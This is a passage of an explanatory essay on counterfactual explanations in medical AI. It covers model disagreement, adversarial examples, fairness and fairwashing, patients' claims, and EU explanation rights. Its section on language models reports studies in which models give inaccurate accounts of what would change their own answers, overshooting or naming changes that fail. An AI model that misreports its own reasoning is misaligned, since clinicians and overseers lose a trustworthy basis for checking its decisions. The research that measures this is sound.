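The rival model also gives the invented patient a score of 1.3, and so the same probability of 0.79, but it gives more weight to BMI and less to glucose. Under the distance used before, its nearest low-risk case has her present glucose and a BMI of 22.3, at a distance of 2.17, compared with 2.6 for changing glucose alone. A clinic using the first model would explain her result by her glucose, and a clinic using the rival would explain it by her BMI. Each explanation is true of its own model and false of the other. For example, lowering her glucose to 5.5 would not make her low-risk under the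 rival model, which would still give her a score of 0.4.

Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, looked for this kind of disagreement in 615 real blood test records from Germany. Of these, 540 came from blood donors and the rest from people with hepatitis, fibrosis (scarring of the liver) or cirrhosis (advanced scarring). Alalawi trained five types of model to tell the four groups apart and ranked the 12 features by their influence on each model. The three types built from decision trees gave closely matching rankings, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The correlations for all other pairs of models were between 0.52 and 0.70.

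Three of the five models each classified 95.1% of the 123 test patients correctly. Two were tree-based, and the third was logistic regression, a weighted sum like the invented patient's score. All five models ranked the liver enzyme AST first, but the logistic regression's feature ranking correlated with those of the two tree-based models at only 0.62 and 0.64, so the three models differed in how much they relied on each feature despite being equally accurate. The comparison is limited because only 15 people in the test set had liver disease, so accuracy mostly reflects the donors. Alalawi also compared rankings, not counterfactual explanations, which the study generated for only one model. Two models that rank features differently will often have different nearest cases, but the study did not measure how often.

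A clinic can test the stability of its explanations itself. Brankovic and colleagues recommend training several versions of a model with different random starts and subsamples and comparing their explanations. For a counterfactual explanation, this means running the altered record through every version and reporting the share that predict the low-risk class. If 19 of 20 do, the explanation probably reflects a pattern in the patients' records, but if only 11 do, it mostly reflects which version the hospital installed.

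### Many explanations, or none

Even when the model is fixed, other cases are almost as close to the patient as the nearest one. For the invented patient, any combination from "glucose 5.53, BMI 31" to "glucose 5.63, BMI 29.5" is within 10% of the shortest distance.

Alalawi's one cirrhosis patient shows how much explanations of the same prediction can differ. DiCE found four altered records that moved the patient into the donor class. One lowered AST, another lowered a different liver enzyme, and the other two changed only some of the four remaining blood values, such as cholesterol and creatinine. DiCE makes random choices, and a separate run for what seems to be the same patient called for more albumin and more bilirubin, although bilirubin normally rises as liver disease worsens. All of these explanations were true of the model, but a clinician who saw only one could not have known that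 there were many others, or that running DiCE again would have produced a different one.

An explanation may also not exist if it has to meet strong guarantees. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine properties that a method might have and proves which combinations are impossible. No method can always return an explanation that names only values the patient does not already have and guarantees that anyone with those values would get another class. Nor can a method always return an explanation that names part of the patient's own record and guarantees that any change to that part would switch the class.

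They derive five types of explanation from these properties. "If your glucose were 5.5" belongs to the weakest type, as do nearly all the explanations that current methods produce. It holds only if the rest of this patient's record stays the same, since 5.5 is not a general cut-off. The stronger local type that names part of the existing record would be "you are high-risk because your glucose is 6.4, and any other value would have put you in another class". That is false for the invented patient, since she would still be high-risk with a glucose of 7. The same goes for her other values and for every combination of them, so she has no explanation of this type.

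Three of the five types can be missing in this way. The weakest type always exists if the search can change every feature. If the search must leave alone the features nobody can act on, that type may be missing too, like the 82-year-old's route to the low-risk class under strict limits. A program may therefore return no explanation because none of that type exists for the model, while a program that always returns one gives a weaker guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper think that the types naming part of the patient's record suit people better when they exist, because they are short. They base this on earlier research into what people prefer and ran no experiment.

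### Explanation or adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues pointed out that searching for a nearest case is essentially the same calculation as attacking a classifier, so passing the first test does not distinguish an explanation from an attack. In an adversarial example, the model is wrong about the altered input. For example, a faint speckle across a chest X-ray changes the model's prediction from "enlarged heart" to "normal", but any radiologist would still see an enlarged heart. To explain the diagnosis, the altered record has to describe someone who really belongs in the comparison class. Attackers also want the change to go unnoticed, whereas an explanation is useless unless the reader can see what changed.

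An adversarial example still describes the model's behaviour accurately, so an auditor can use it, but a clinician has to be able to recognise it as adversarial. It helps to check whether real patients with similar records have the diagnosis in question and whether rival models make the same prediction. A change that alters one model's prediction but none of its rivals' probably exploits a quirk of that model, though some adversarial changes cause errors in several models at once.

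Neither check detects the problem in the case of the hospital visitor who takes cough drops. A record without symptoms is ordinary, most people who have one are uninfected, and every accurate model will classify it as low-risk, even though the visitor is not.

### Explanations that a language model puts into words

A clinician can also describe a case to a language model, get an answer, and ask what would have changed it. The reply reads like a counterfactual explanation, but no program has searched for the most similar case that gets a different answer or checked that the answer would change. The clinician can check this by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation, where its first answer cannot influence the second.

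In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models' explanations of their own answers. One task was to decide whether a person had heart disease from their age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers asked each model about all 1,936 combinations in their dataset, so they knew where its answers switched. When they simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but overshot by half the span of the data on average. In about a third of its replies, it chose the most extreme values available.

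A correct explanation tells the clinician very little if it changes the patient's values more than necessary. If a model's answer switches at a blood pressure of 130, "I would have said low risk at 110" is correct but doesn't show where the threshold is. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, most of the changes the models gave were too small to do so, and o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time. On the heart disease task, no model found the nearest case that would reverse its answer for more than 19% of people.

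Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause, which seemed to be that the model did not try to predict its own answer. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never considered whether the altered case would change its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other system made the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate on a house-price task from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable answers did not explain the failures, at least for the model they tested, because 91% of its failed explanations also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic did not explain them either, since the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly.

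*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found the same weakness with school mathematics. A model asked to rewrite a problem so that its answer became 25 produced one whose answer was 22.

Larger models do better by one measure. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and success, but they started with larger models and used a harder test that also measured how far each change overshot. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are probably too low for those models, but they are still a reason to run the check.

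Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits then fell more often on words that people had marked as important and stayed closer to the original text, but they changed the model's answer less reliably. So a prompt that makes an explanation look more sensible to a doctor can also make it less true of the model.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) is the closest test to clinical use. Six language models answered 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. After each answer, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a particular other option correct, and then answer the new version. One success concerned the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man of 50 kg. Changing his weight to 100 kg raised the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, which was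 the target. In a failure, the model changed the sex of a 24-year-old man with bowel disease, and its answer stayed the same.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In more than half of the failures the answer did not change, and in about a quarter the model had rewritten too much of the case. Models that answered most questions correctly did not always succeed at changing the answer. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, got 87.1% of the questions right and succeeded with 63.3% of its changes, but a version of DeepSeek that got 81.6% right succeeded with only 10.0%. The test was strict because the target was simply the first other option on the list, and for some questions no small change to the patient could have made that option correct. It was also lenient in that language models, not clinicians, judged whether each change was realistic.

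The same study added a sentence about race and sex to the start of each question, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", without changing the medical facts. Over 5,400 comparisons, the answer differed from the one without the sentence 20.3% of the time. There are three reasons to treat that figure with caution. The rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, which does not fit the overall rate. The models also answered with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed if the same question had been repeated. And the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case, as in one question that described a 45-year-old white man and then a 25-year-old woman.

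Even a much smaller true rate would matter for explanations. A model whose answer depends partly on the word "Black" or "female" can still give a laboratory value as the explanation, and that explanation can pass the test because changing the value does change the answer. The reply would not reveal that the answer also depends on the word, so someone has to change the word and query the model again to find out.

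## What the explanation justifies telling the patient

Even if a counterfactual explanation passes all of these tests, so that it is faithful to the model and survives retraining, a doctor can still make mistakes when repeating it to a patient. In the clinic where an illness raises a blood marker, 90 of 100 ill patients and 20 of 100 well ones have a high reading. A doctor there might tell a patient with a high reading, "The computer rightly and fairly classed you as ill because of your high marker, which is what's making you ill, so take these tablets to bring it down and you'll get better."

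That sentence contains six claims. The explanation, that a normal marker would have put her in the other class, supports only the claim about why the computer chose her class. The table lists what the doctor would need to support the other five, and what the doctor could then honestly tell her. The trial results and the comparison of men and women are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Claim | Does the explanation support it alone? | Further evidence | What the doctor could say |
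|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model gave this class | Yes, once someone has run the altered record through the model | None for this reason; other altered records may show other reasons | "The program classed you as ill because your marker is high. With a normal marker it would have classed you as well." |
| The class is correct | No | The model's results on similar patients, and a test that doesn't rely on the marker | "About 82 in 100 of our patients with a high marker have the illness, so I'd like to do a scan." |
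| What caused the illness | No | Studies of what causes the illness, and signs that the cause was at work in this patient | "The illness raises the marker, so the marker didn't make you ill. I don't know yet what did." |
| What to do | No | A trial that counts recoveries, and the patient's other conditions and wishes | "These tablets would lower your marker without treating the illness. I'd suggest a different drug." |
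| The result will follow for this patient | No | Trial results give the odds; her own response may later show more | "In the trial, 40 in 100 recovered with this drug and 20 in 100 without it. I can't promise you'll be one of them." |
| The decision was fair | No, though it can show that a protected attribute such as sex affected the class | Error rates for each group, and a judgement about which differences are acceptable | "Your sex made no difference to your result, but the program misses ill women more often than ill men." |

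### Explaining the output and justifying the diagnosis

The clinic's 110 patients with a high marker all get the same explanation. It is true for all of them, including the 20 who are well and whom the model misclassified. Hearing it therefore does not change a patient's probability of being ill, which remains 0.82.

A program computes the explanation from the model and the patient's record, and her actual state of health is not an input. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite Biran and McKeown's distinction between an explanation, which answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?", and a justification, which answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?"

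Suppose a screening service uses the same model on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The marker is high in 90 of the ill people and in 180 of the 900 well ones, so only a third of the people with a high marker are ill. Because the model learned from the first clinic's records, it still returns 0.82, and its explanation is as true as before. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in their September editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, that an explanation may persuade people while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable, and in this example the explanation gives none.

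Some critics conclude that medicine should put less effort into explanations and more into checking results. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demands for explainable medical AI may be misplaced. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, London reasons that doctors often succeed without a sound causal theory by relying on tested associations, so accuracy should take priority over explanation.

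Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues wrote in 2021 of the "false hope" of explainable AI. Their main objection, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), is that explanation methods can help people examine a model in general, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and falls back on intuition. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on the same work to argue that current methods can't give clinicians the reasons behind an individual prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to justify predictions by validating the model thoroughly in many different populations.

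They are right about whether the class is correct, because nothing in the explanation separates the 90 ill patients from the 20 well ones. Validation in each setting would show the doctor how many of the patients given this diagnosis are ill, 82 in 100 at the clinic and 33 in 100 at the screening service.

The objection is much weaker for claims about why the model gave this class, at least for records like this patient's. Cinà and colleagues point out that it applies mostly to images. If a program highlights part of a scan and a doctor recognises a kidney there, nobody knows whether the model also picked out a kidney. But a marker reading has a clear meaning, and anyone with access to the model can enter a normal value and see the class change.

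Mittelstadt and colleagues make a related case for contrastive explanations over the simplified models that many explanation programs fit around a prediction. Someone might take an insect with six legs and four wings for a bee. Hearing that it has three wings won't change their mind, since it may have lost one, but hearing that it has two may well do so, since flies have two. A single number for the importance of wings can't reflect this difference. A contrastive explanation avoids the problem by giving a specific alternative record and its exact result. But it gives only one alternative, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that if the user cares about a different one, the explanation won't help her judge whether the decision was justifiable.

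An explanation can give a doctor good grounds for doubting a predicted class, though it gives hardly any for believing one. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples and this patient's marker was really normal. Her probability of illness would then be 0.11, but no study of the model's accuracy would reveal the mix-up. The explanation shows that her class depends entirely on one reading, which gives the doctor a reason to repeat that test. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a clinician distrusts a prediction because the explanation treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

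An explanation can also show where to look for better evidence. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a method by Schuhmacher and colleagues for a network that classifies tissue slices as cancerous or cancer-free and marks the areas that influenced the result. The researchers hypothesise that the marked areas contain tumour, which a laboratory can test by staining the same tissue for known cancer genes. If the stain shows cancer there, the stain supports the diagnosis, and the explanation has only helped the pathologist decide where to stain.

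### Accurate models that don't help

The critics' preference for validation raises the question of what exactly was validated. *To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examined a program in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts the dispatcher. Dispatchers alone recognise about 75% of cases. In a study of past calls, the program recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts recognised cardiac arrest no better than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts.

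Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may have distrusted the program because it gave many false alarms and its alerts didn't show which part of the conversation had triggered them. This is plausible, but the trial didn't compare alerts with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue more generally that a less accurate but more interpretable system may sometimes do patients more good, since accuracy helps only if people use the predictions well.

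The Copenhagen trial gives both sides some support. The program's accuracy didn't lead to better recognition of cardiac arrest, which is what Hatherley and colleagues would expect, but it took a trial to find that out, as London would insist. For the patient with the high marker, "this program is usually right" and "you are better off because we use this program" are therefore separate claims, and a validation study can support the first without supporting the second.

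### What caused the illness

The claim that the high marker is making her ill goes furthest beyond the evidence and is an easy mistake to make. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may read an explanation as causal when it shows only a correlation. Wachter and colleagues did not claim that their explanations identify real-world causes.

People disagree about what evidence supports a causal claim. Mattioli and Pelillo discuss a demanding standard from the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who require both a statistical association between the supposed cause and the disease and a mechanism by which the cause produces the disease. The marker easily meets the first requirement, since 82% of patients with a high reading are ill, compared with 11% of those without one. It fails the second because the mechanism runs from the illness to the marker.

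A doctor who knows what generally causes a disease still has to show that it caused this patient's case. Boge and Mosig sketch how a program might help do this for lung cancer. One network would mark both tumour and tar deposits in a tissue sample. If it found both, the doctor could suggest that the patient's cancer came from smoking, or from some other source of tar, and a laboratory could check the deposits chemically. This explanation would be about the patient's lungs as well as the network.

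A doctor can usually give only a probability that a particular factor caused a patient's illness. Suppose that 20 in 100 people exposed to some substance develop an illness, compared with 10 in 100 similar people who weren't exposed. The substance then accounts for at least 10 of the 20 cases, but those figures can't show which 10. Many illnesses also have several interacting causes, which Mattioli and Pelillo report that the philosopher Ren Zong Qiu calls a web of causation. The evidence often supports saying only that "smoking probably contributed", even where "if you had never smoked, the program would have classed you as low-risk" is exactly true of the model.

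### What to do

A recommendation can be well justified without an explanation. Boge and Mosig give the example of lithium, which randomised trials support as a treatment for bipolar disorder although nobody has established how it works. A doctor has good reason to prescribe it, which is London's point. The marker patient, by contrast, has a complete explanation of the model's output but no reason to take the tablets.

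Boge and Mosig's other example supports the need for explanation. James Lind showed in 1753 that lemons cured sailors of scurvy, in what many people regard as the first randomised controlled trial. But lemon juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. Doctors argued about the remedy for more than a century, until the discovery of vitamin C explained these failures. So Lind's trial was a good reason to give sailors lemons, but a captain also needed to know why lemons worked to be confident that a particular barrel of juice would cure scurvy.

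The explanation that helped there was a theory of the disease. An explanation of a classifier's output helps in the same way only if the classifier's features are causes of the illness and the model gets their effects right. Boge and Mosig say that one could, in principle, test this by changing a real object to match the altered record and seeing whether its true class changes. They add that this is rarely possible with patients, since nobody can alter a person's age or reshape a tumour to match an altered scan.

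The doctor can lower the marker with tablets, but when the patients' readings become normal, they are still ill. Boge and Mosig say that a successful test of this kind would be evidence that the model's output was correct. But the failed test here doesn't count against the output. The model correctly classed 90 of the 110 patients as ill, and its explanation was true for all of them. The experiment refutes the belief that lowering the marker cures the illness, which somebody added to the explanation.

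In recent work, Mattioli and Pelillo try to rule out such additions by proposing that medical explanations must support intervention. Developers should check whether an explanation correctly describes what would happen if somebody acted, as well as whether it is faithful to the model. The marker explanation rightly fails this check.

They apply the standard less strictly to counterfactual explanations than the example suggests they should. They recommend causal models, causal inference "or counterfactuals" over methods that show only associations, and they prefer a program that alters chest X-rays until a pneumonia classifier changes its diagnosis to heatmaps. The altered X-ray is more informative than a heatmap because it shows a change that is enough to switch the output. But no doctor can treat pneumonia by altering an X-ray, and "if your marker were normal" is also a counterfactual, so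 the wording of an explanation can't show whether it describes causes.

### Contesting a class and acting on it

Requiring every explanation to support intervention would also exclude some that patients need. König and colleagues, who introduced improvement-focused recourse, distinguish explanations for contesting a decision from advice for acting on it. A person contesting a decision asks whether it is correct by common-sense, moral or legal standards, so she needs an explanation that is true to the model and fairly complete. If she wants to act, she needs advice that is true to the underlying process. That advice can be selective, because it should mention only what she can usefully change.

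The marker patient may want both to contest the class and to act on it. To contest it, she has to know that the marker decided it. She might then point out that she had an infection last week, and if infections also raise the marker, the doctor should test again. To act, she needs to be told which drug treats the illness, and that lowering the marker does not treat it. If a developer left the marker out of her explanation because changing it does her no good, she would lose her grounds for objecting, but if the doctor presented it as something to work on, she would take tablets that lower the marker without treating the illness.

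König and colleagues acknowledge that the purposes can overlap, since a patient who successfully contests her predicted class may get what she wanted without changing anything. Wachter and colleagues intended one form of explanation to serve both purposes, and it does when a value was mistyped. In other cases, the doctor has to decide which question the patient is asking, and may have to give her two answers.

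### Promising a result

A doctor who says "you'll get better" is predicting what will happen to one person, but the explanation only supports a prediction of the model's output. Even that output is hard to promise. Suppose the clinic promises that any patient who brings her marker down to normal will be classified as "well". If all 110 patients with a high marker took the tablets, the model would give each of them a 0.11 probability of illness, but 90 would still be ill. The clinic would then have to keep misclassifying those 90 or break its promise. König and colleagues call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, a patient may take tablets for months and then find that a new version of the model no longer relies on the marker.

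They argue that advice aimed at the illness avoids the difficulty, because any accurate model will correctly classify a patient who has really recovered. This is a strong reason for a clinic to discuss the patient's health and make no promises about the model's future output.

The drug's effect on her health is uncertain too, even after a good trial. In the invented trial, 40 in 100 patients recovered with the drug and 20 in 100 without it. If everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, the drug makes the difference for 20 patients in 100. But the same results could arise if the drug cured 40 in 100 who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevented the recovery of 20 others. The share of patients whom the drug cures could therefore be from 20% to 40%, and the share whom it harms from 0% to 20%. A larger trial would estimate the two recovery rates more precisely,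 but it wouldn't show which of these possibilities is right.

A doctor can sometimes get more evidence about the individual. If a drug's effect wears off quickly, as with many blood pressure drugs, the doctor can start it, stop it, start it again and measure the patient each time. Recovery from an illness generally happens only once, so the best anyone can offer is the trial figures, perhaps narrowed to patients like her.

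### Features the explanation leaves out

The claim that the decision was fair often rests on what the explanation leaves out. The patient's explanation mentions the marker but not her sex, so she may reasonably suppose that her sex played no part. Wachter and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow. If a program's altered record changes someone's race, then the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But an altered record that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual explanation describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

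For example, they trained a network to predict law students' grades and asked what would bring each of five students to an average prediction. The explanations for the two black students combined a higher exam mark with being white. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam mark. Race influenced the network's predictions, but a white student who read only his own explanation would have found no sign of it.

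The same can happen to the person at a disadvantage. Suppose a model classes men as ill when their marker is above 12 and women when it is above 10. It would class a woman with a reading of 11 as ill, but not a man with the same reading. By most measures of distance, one point on the marker is a smaller change than a different sex, so her explanation will be that she would have been classed as healthy with a reading of 10. Changing only her sex would also have switched the class. If the program keeps sex fixed because patients can't act on it, none of its explanations will mention sex. This spares patients useless advice, but it also hides the feature that someone checking for discrimination is looking for.

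A clinic could use this to mislead patients. Amann and colleagues describe how a vendor could offer explanations that accurately match the model's decision process but omit part of it, a practice critics call "fairwashing". Mittelstadt and colleagues raise a similar concern about explanations that cite an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected one. A clinic could choose from many altered records and show patients only those that leave sex out, while still giving only faithful explanations.

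A direct test is to change only the patient's sex in the record and run the model again. If the class changes, the decision depended on her sex, but that alone doesn't make it unfair. Laboratories use different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests, such as haemoglobin, because healthy men and women differ. Wachter and colleagues note that using a protected attribute may be justified, so somebody still has to judge whether this use is acceptable.

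An unchanged class also doesn't show that the model is fair. In the original clinic, where the model uses only the marker, suppose that half of the 100 ill patients are women, and that the marker is high in 49 of the 50 ill men but only 41 of the 50 ill women. There are still 90 ill patients with a high reading, so the probabilities of 0.82 and 0.11 don't change. Changing a patient's sex never changes her class, because the model doesn't use sex, and no explanation could truthfully mention it. Yet the model misses one ill man and nine ill women.

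Only a comparison of error rates across the two groups reveals this. Wachter and colleagues think it is unclear whether explaining individual decisions can help enforce fairness at all, and they expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the best tool for finding systematic bias. They also cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithms that relied mainly on features people considered fair became less accurate and slightly more racist. A patient's sense that the reasons in her explanation sound fair is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

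### What the explanation is for

The claims differ because each would let the patient draw a different conclusion. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) build a general account of explanation on this idea in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They argue that an explanation is good to the extent that it lets a particular audience draw the inferences it needs for a particular purpose. On this account, the question of whether a model is explainable has no definite answer unless we specify to whom and for what purpose.

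Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with a brain injury will regain consciousness within 12 months. The model is a weighted sum of nine features, some of them measures of activity in known brain networks, and its builders called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists, who can compare its features with earlier findings, but a family deciding whether to continue life support has a different purpose. The model was 88% accurate on new data. Eight patients in that group regained consciousness, although doctors had given all of them scores low enough for a family to withdraw life support legally. The model correctly predicted seven of these recoveries but predicted that the eighth patient would not recover. A true account of the features behind that prediction would not have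 helped the family decide whether to believe the prediction.

Nyrup and Robinson also discuss a study of a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians in the study had little interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know which data the program used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Those facts would help them decide whether to trust the predicted class, which a counterfactual explanation could not do by itself.

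An obvious objection to this account is that it lets almost anything count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson consider a case in which a model predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose of an explanation were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, one based on the position of the stars might be good enough. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose. Patients and relatives also want a true account, and a widely accepted principle of medical ethics entitles them to truthful information about their condition and the basis for decisions about it.

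The marker patient is a harder case than the astrology because most of what she hears is true. Her marker is high, the tablets will lower it, and the model will then classify her as healthy. She could build a coherent, encouraging story from these facts and remain ill. The explanation is bad if her purpose is to get better, but it would serve her well if she only wanted to leave the "ill" class, perhaps because an insurer uses it. Nyrup and Robinson's account shows this difference but does not settle which purpose the doctor should serve. They say that takes a separate ethical argument. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, contend that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

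Mattioli and Pelillo also want explanations to differ by audience. They write that physicians need causal and probabilistic detail to justify an intervention, while for patients a clear and plausible narrative is often more important. This is reasonable advice about detail, but a doctor could misread it as permission to apply a lower standard of evidence. The patient doesn't need to know the mechanism or the trial's design, but because she will take the tablets, she needs to know as surely as her doctor does that lowering the marker won't treat the illness.

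## What the law entitles the patient to be told

Whether a patient has a legal right to an explanation depends on where she lives, whether a person or a program made the decision, and the kind of software involved. Two European Union (EU) regulations give people a right to an explanation of some computer-assisted decisions, but they mostly don't cover the ordinary case, in which a doctor consults diagnostic software and then decides. In the United States and Britain, patients can rely on the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to describe the alternatives to a treatment.

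### Decisions that nobody reviews

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

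The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her as unable to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

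The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. She must also be able to understand which of her data the program used. The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But the Court offered this as one possibility, for a credit profile, so a hospital can't assume that it will always be enough.

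A single counterfactual explanation can also leave out data that the model used. Suppose a clinic lets the invented diabetes model decide, without human review, who gets a place on a prevention course. A woman of 50 with a BMI of 27 and a glucose of 5.8 mmol/L has a score of −0.3, so the model classes her as low-risk and she doesn't get a place. The explanation based on her nearest case is "with a glucose above 6.0, you would have got a place". This tells her that the model used her glucose, but not that it used her age and BMI. Two more explanations would tell her that she would also have got a place if her BMI had been above 30, or if she had been over 60. She needs the one about age if she wants to object that the clinic is rationing the course by age.

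According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people contest automated decisions, so the explanation has to be faithful to the model. A clinic that drops age from its explanations because patients can't change it would omit something the judgment requires. A clinic that passes on a language model's unchecked account of its own answer would also fall short of the judgment, since that account may not describe the procedure the model applied.

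The company that sold the model might reasonably object that the three sentences reveal the model. They show that 1 mmol/L of glucose counts 15 times as much as a point of BMI, and a point of BMI 3.3 times as much as a year of age, which are the model's exact proportions. The Court held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. It ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

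The larger obstacle for patients is that Article 22 covers few medical decisions. Automated decisions may not be based on health data or other sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. A clinician also usually makes the final decision. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. It also cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which a program's wrong suggestions made even experienced readers more likely to make the wrong diagnosis.

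Patients might argue that a doctor who nearly always follows the program is not really deciding. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is an open question whether that reasoning extends to a doctor who draws strongly on a risk score.

A patient whom Article 22 covers can ask for a human to intervene, express her view and contest the decision. But *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that nobody has to act on her view, and that asking for human intervention is different from asking for a new result.

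The right to see one's own data, by contrast, doesn't depend on who made the decision. The Court treated this right as the way to check that the data are correct, and treated the credit profile as something the woman could ask to see. By the same reasoning, a patient could ask for her recorded values, her score and her class. This would fill the gap in the Pima sentences, which gave a target for insulin but not the patient's own level.

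### Decisions in which a doctor uses the software

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when the decision isn't fully automated. Under Article 86, as amended and published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it mainly adds protection where a human made the decision.

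However, Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III, which lists uses. Medical devices are usually high-risk under Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws, including the medical device rules. Software sold as a diagnostic device therefore falls outside Article 86 unless its use is also listed in Annex III. Ankolekar describes the Act as giving patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, and rightly observes that many medical systems will count as high-risk, but doesn't mention this limit.

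The list includes some health uses, such as programs that sort emergency calls, triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public health services or set the price of health insurance. The Copenhagen program that listens for cardiac arrest would probably qualify. A system can also fall under both annexes. *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing that predates the latest amendments, argues that both sets of rules then apply, though it notes some dissent. The amendments support this reading, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* specifies which safety assessment a manufacturer should follow when a system falls under both.

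A provider can take a system off the list by arguing that it does only minor work, such as preparing material for a human assessment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that affected people would then lose their right to an explanation. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which should rule out most programs that score a patient's health.

The right is weaker still for now because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for products such as medical devices. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Council of the European Union, 2026). They postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include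 the classification rules. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists the Act's general provisions as applying from 2 August 2026.

Read literally, Article 86 already gives patients the right to an explanation, but they probably can't use it until December 2027, because no system has to count as high-risk under Annex III before then. Systems in use before that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs a triage program now and never has it significantly redesigned might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

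Where the right applies, a contrastive explanation would satisfy only part of it. Suppose a triage program puts a man with chest pain in the second priority group, and the hospital tells him that a pulse above 120 would have put him in the first. That threshold may well be a main element of the decision. He is also entitled to know what part the program played, for example whether a nurse saw him before seeing its output, and whether she could overrule it. A search for the nearest case cannot produce that information, because it concerns how the staff used the program.

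### Consent to a treatment

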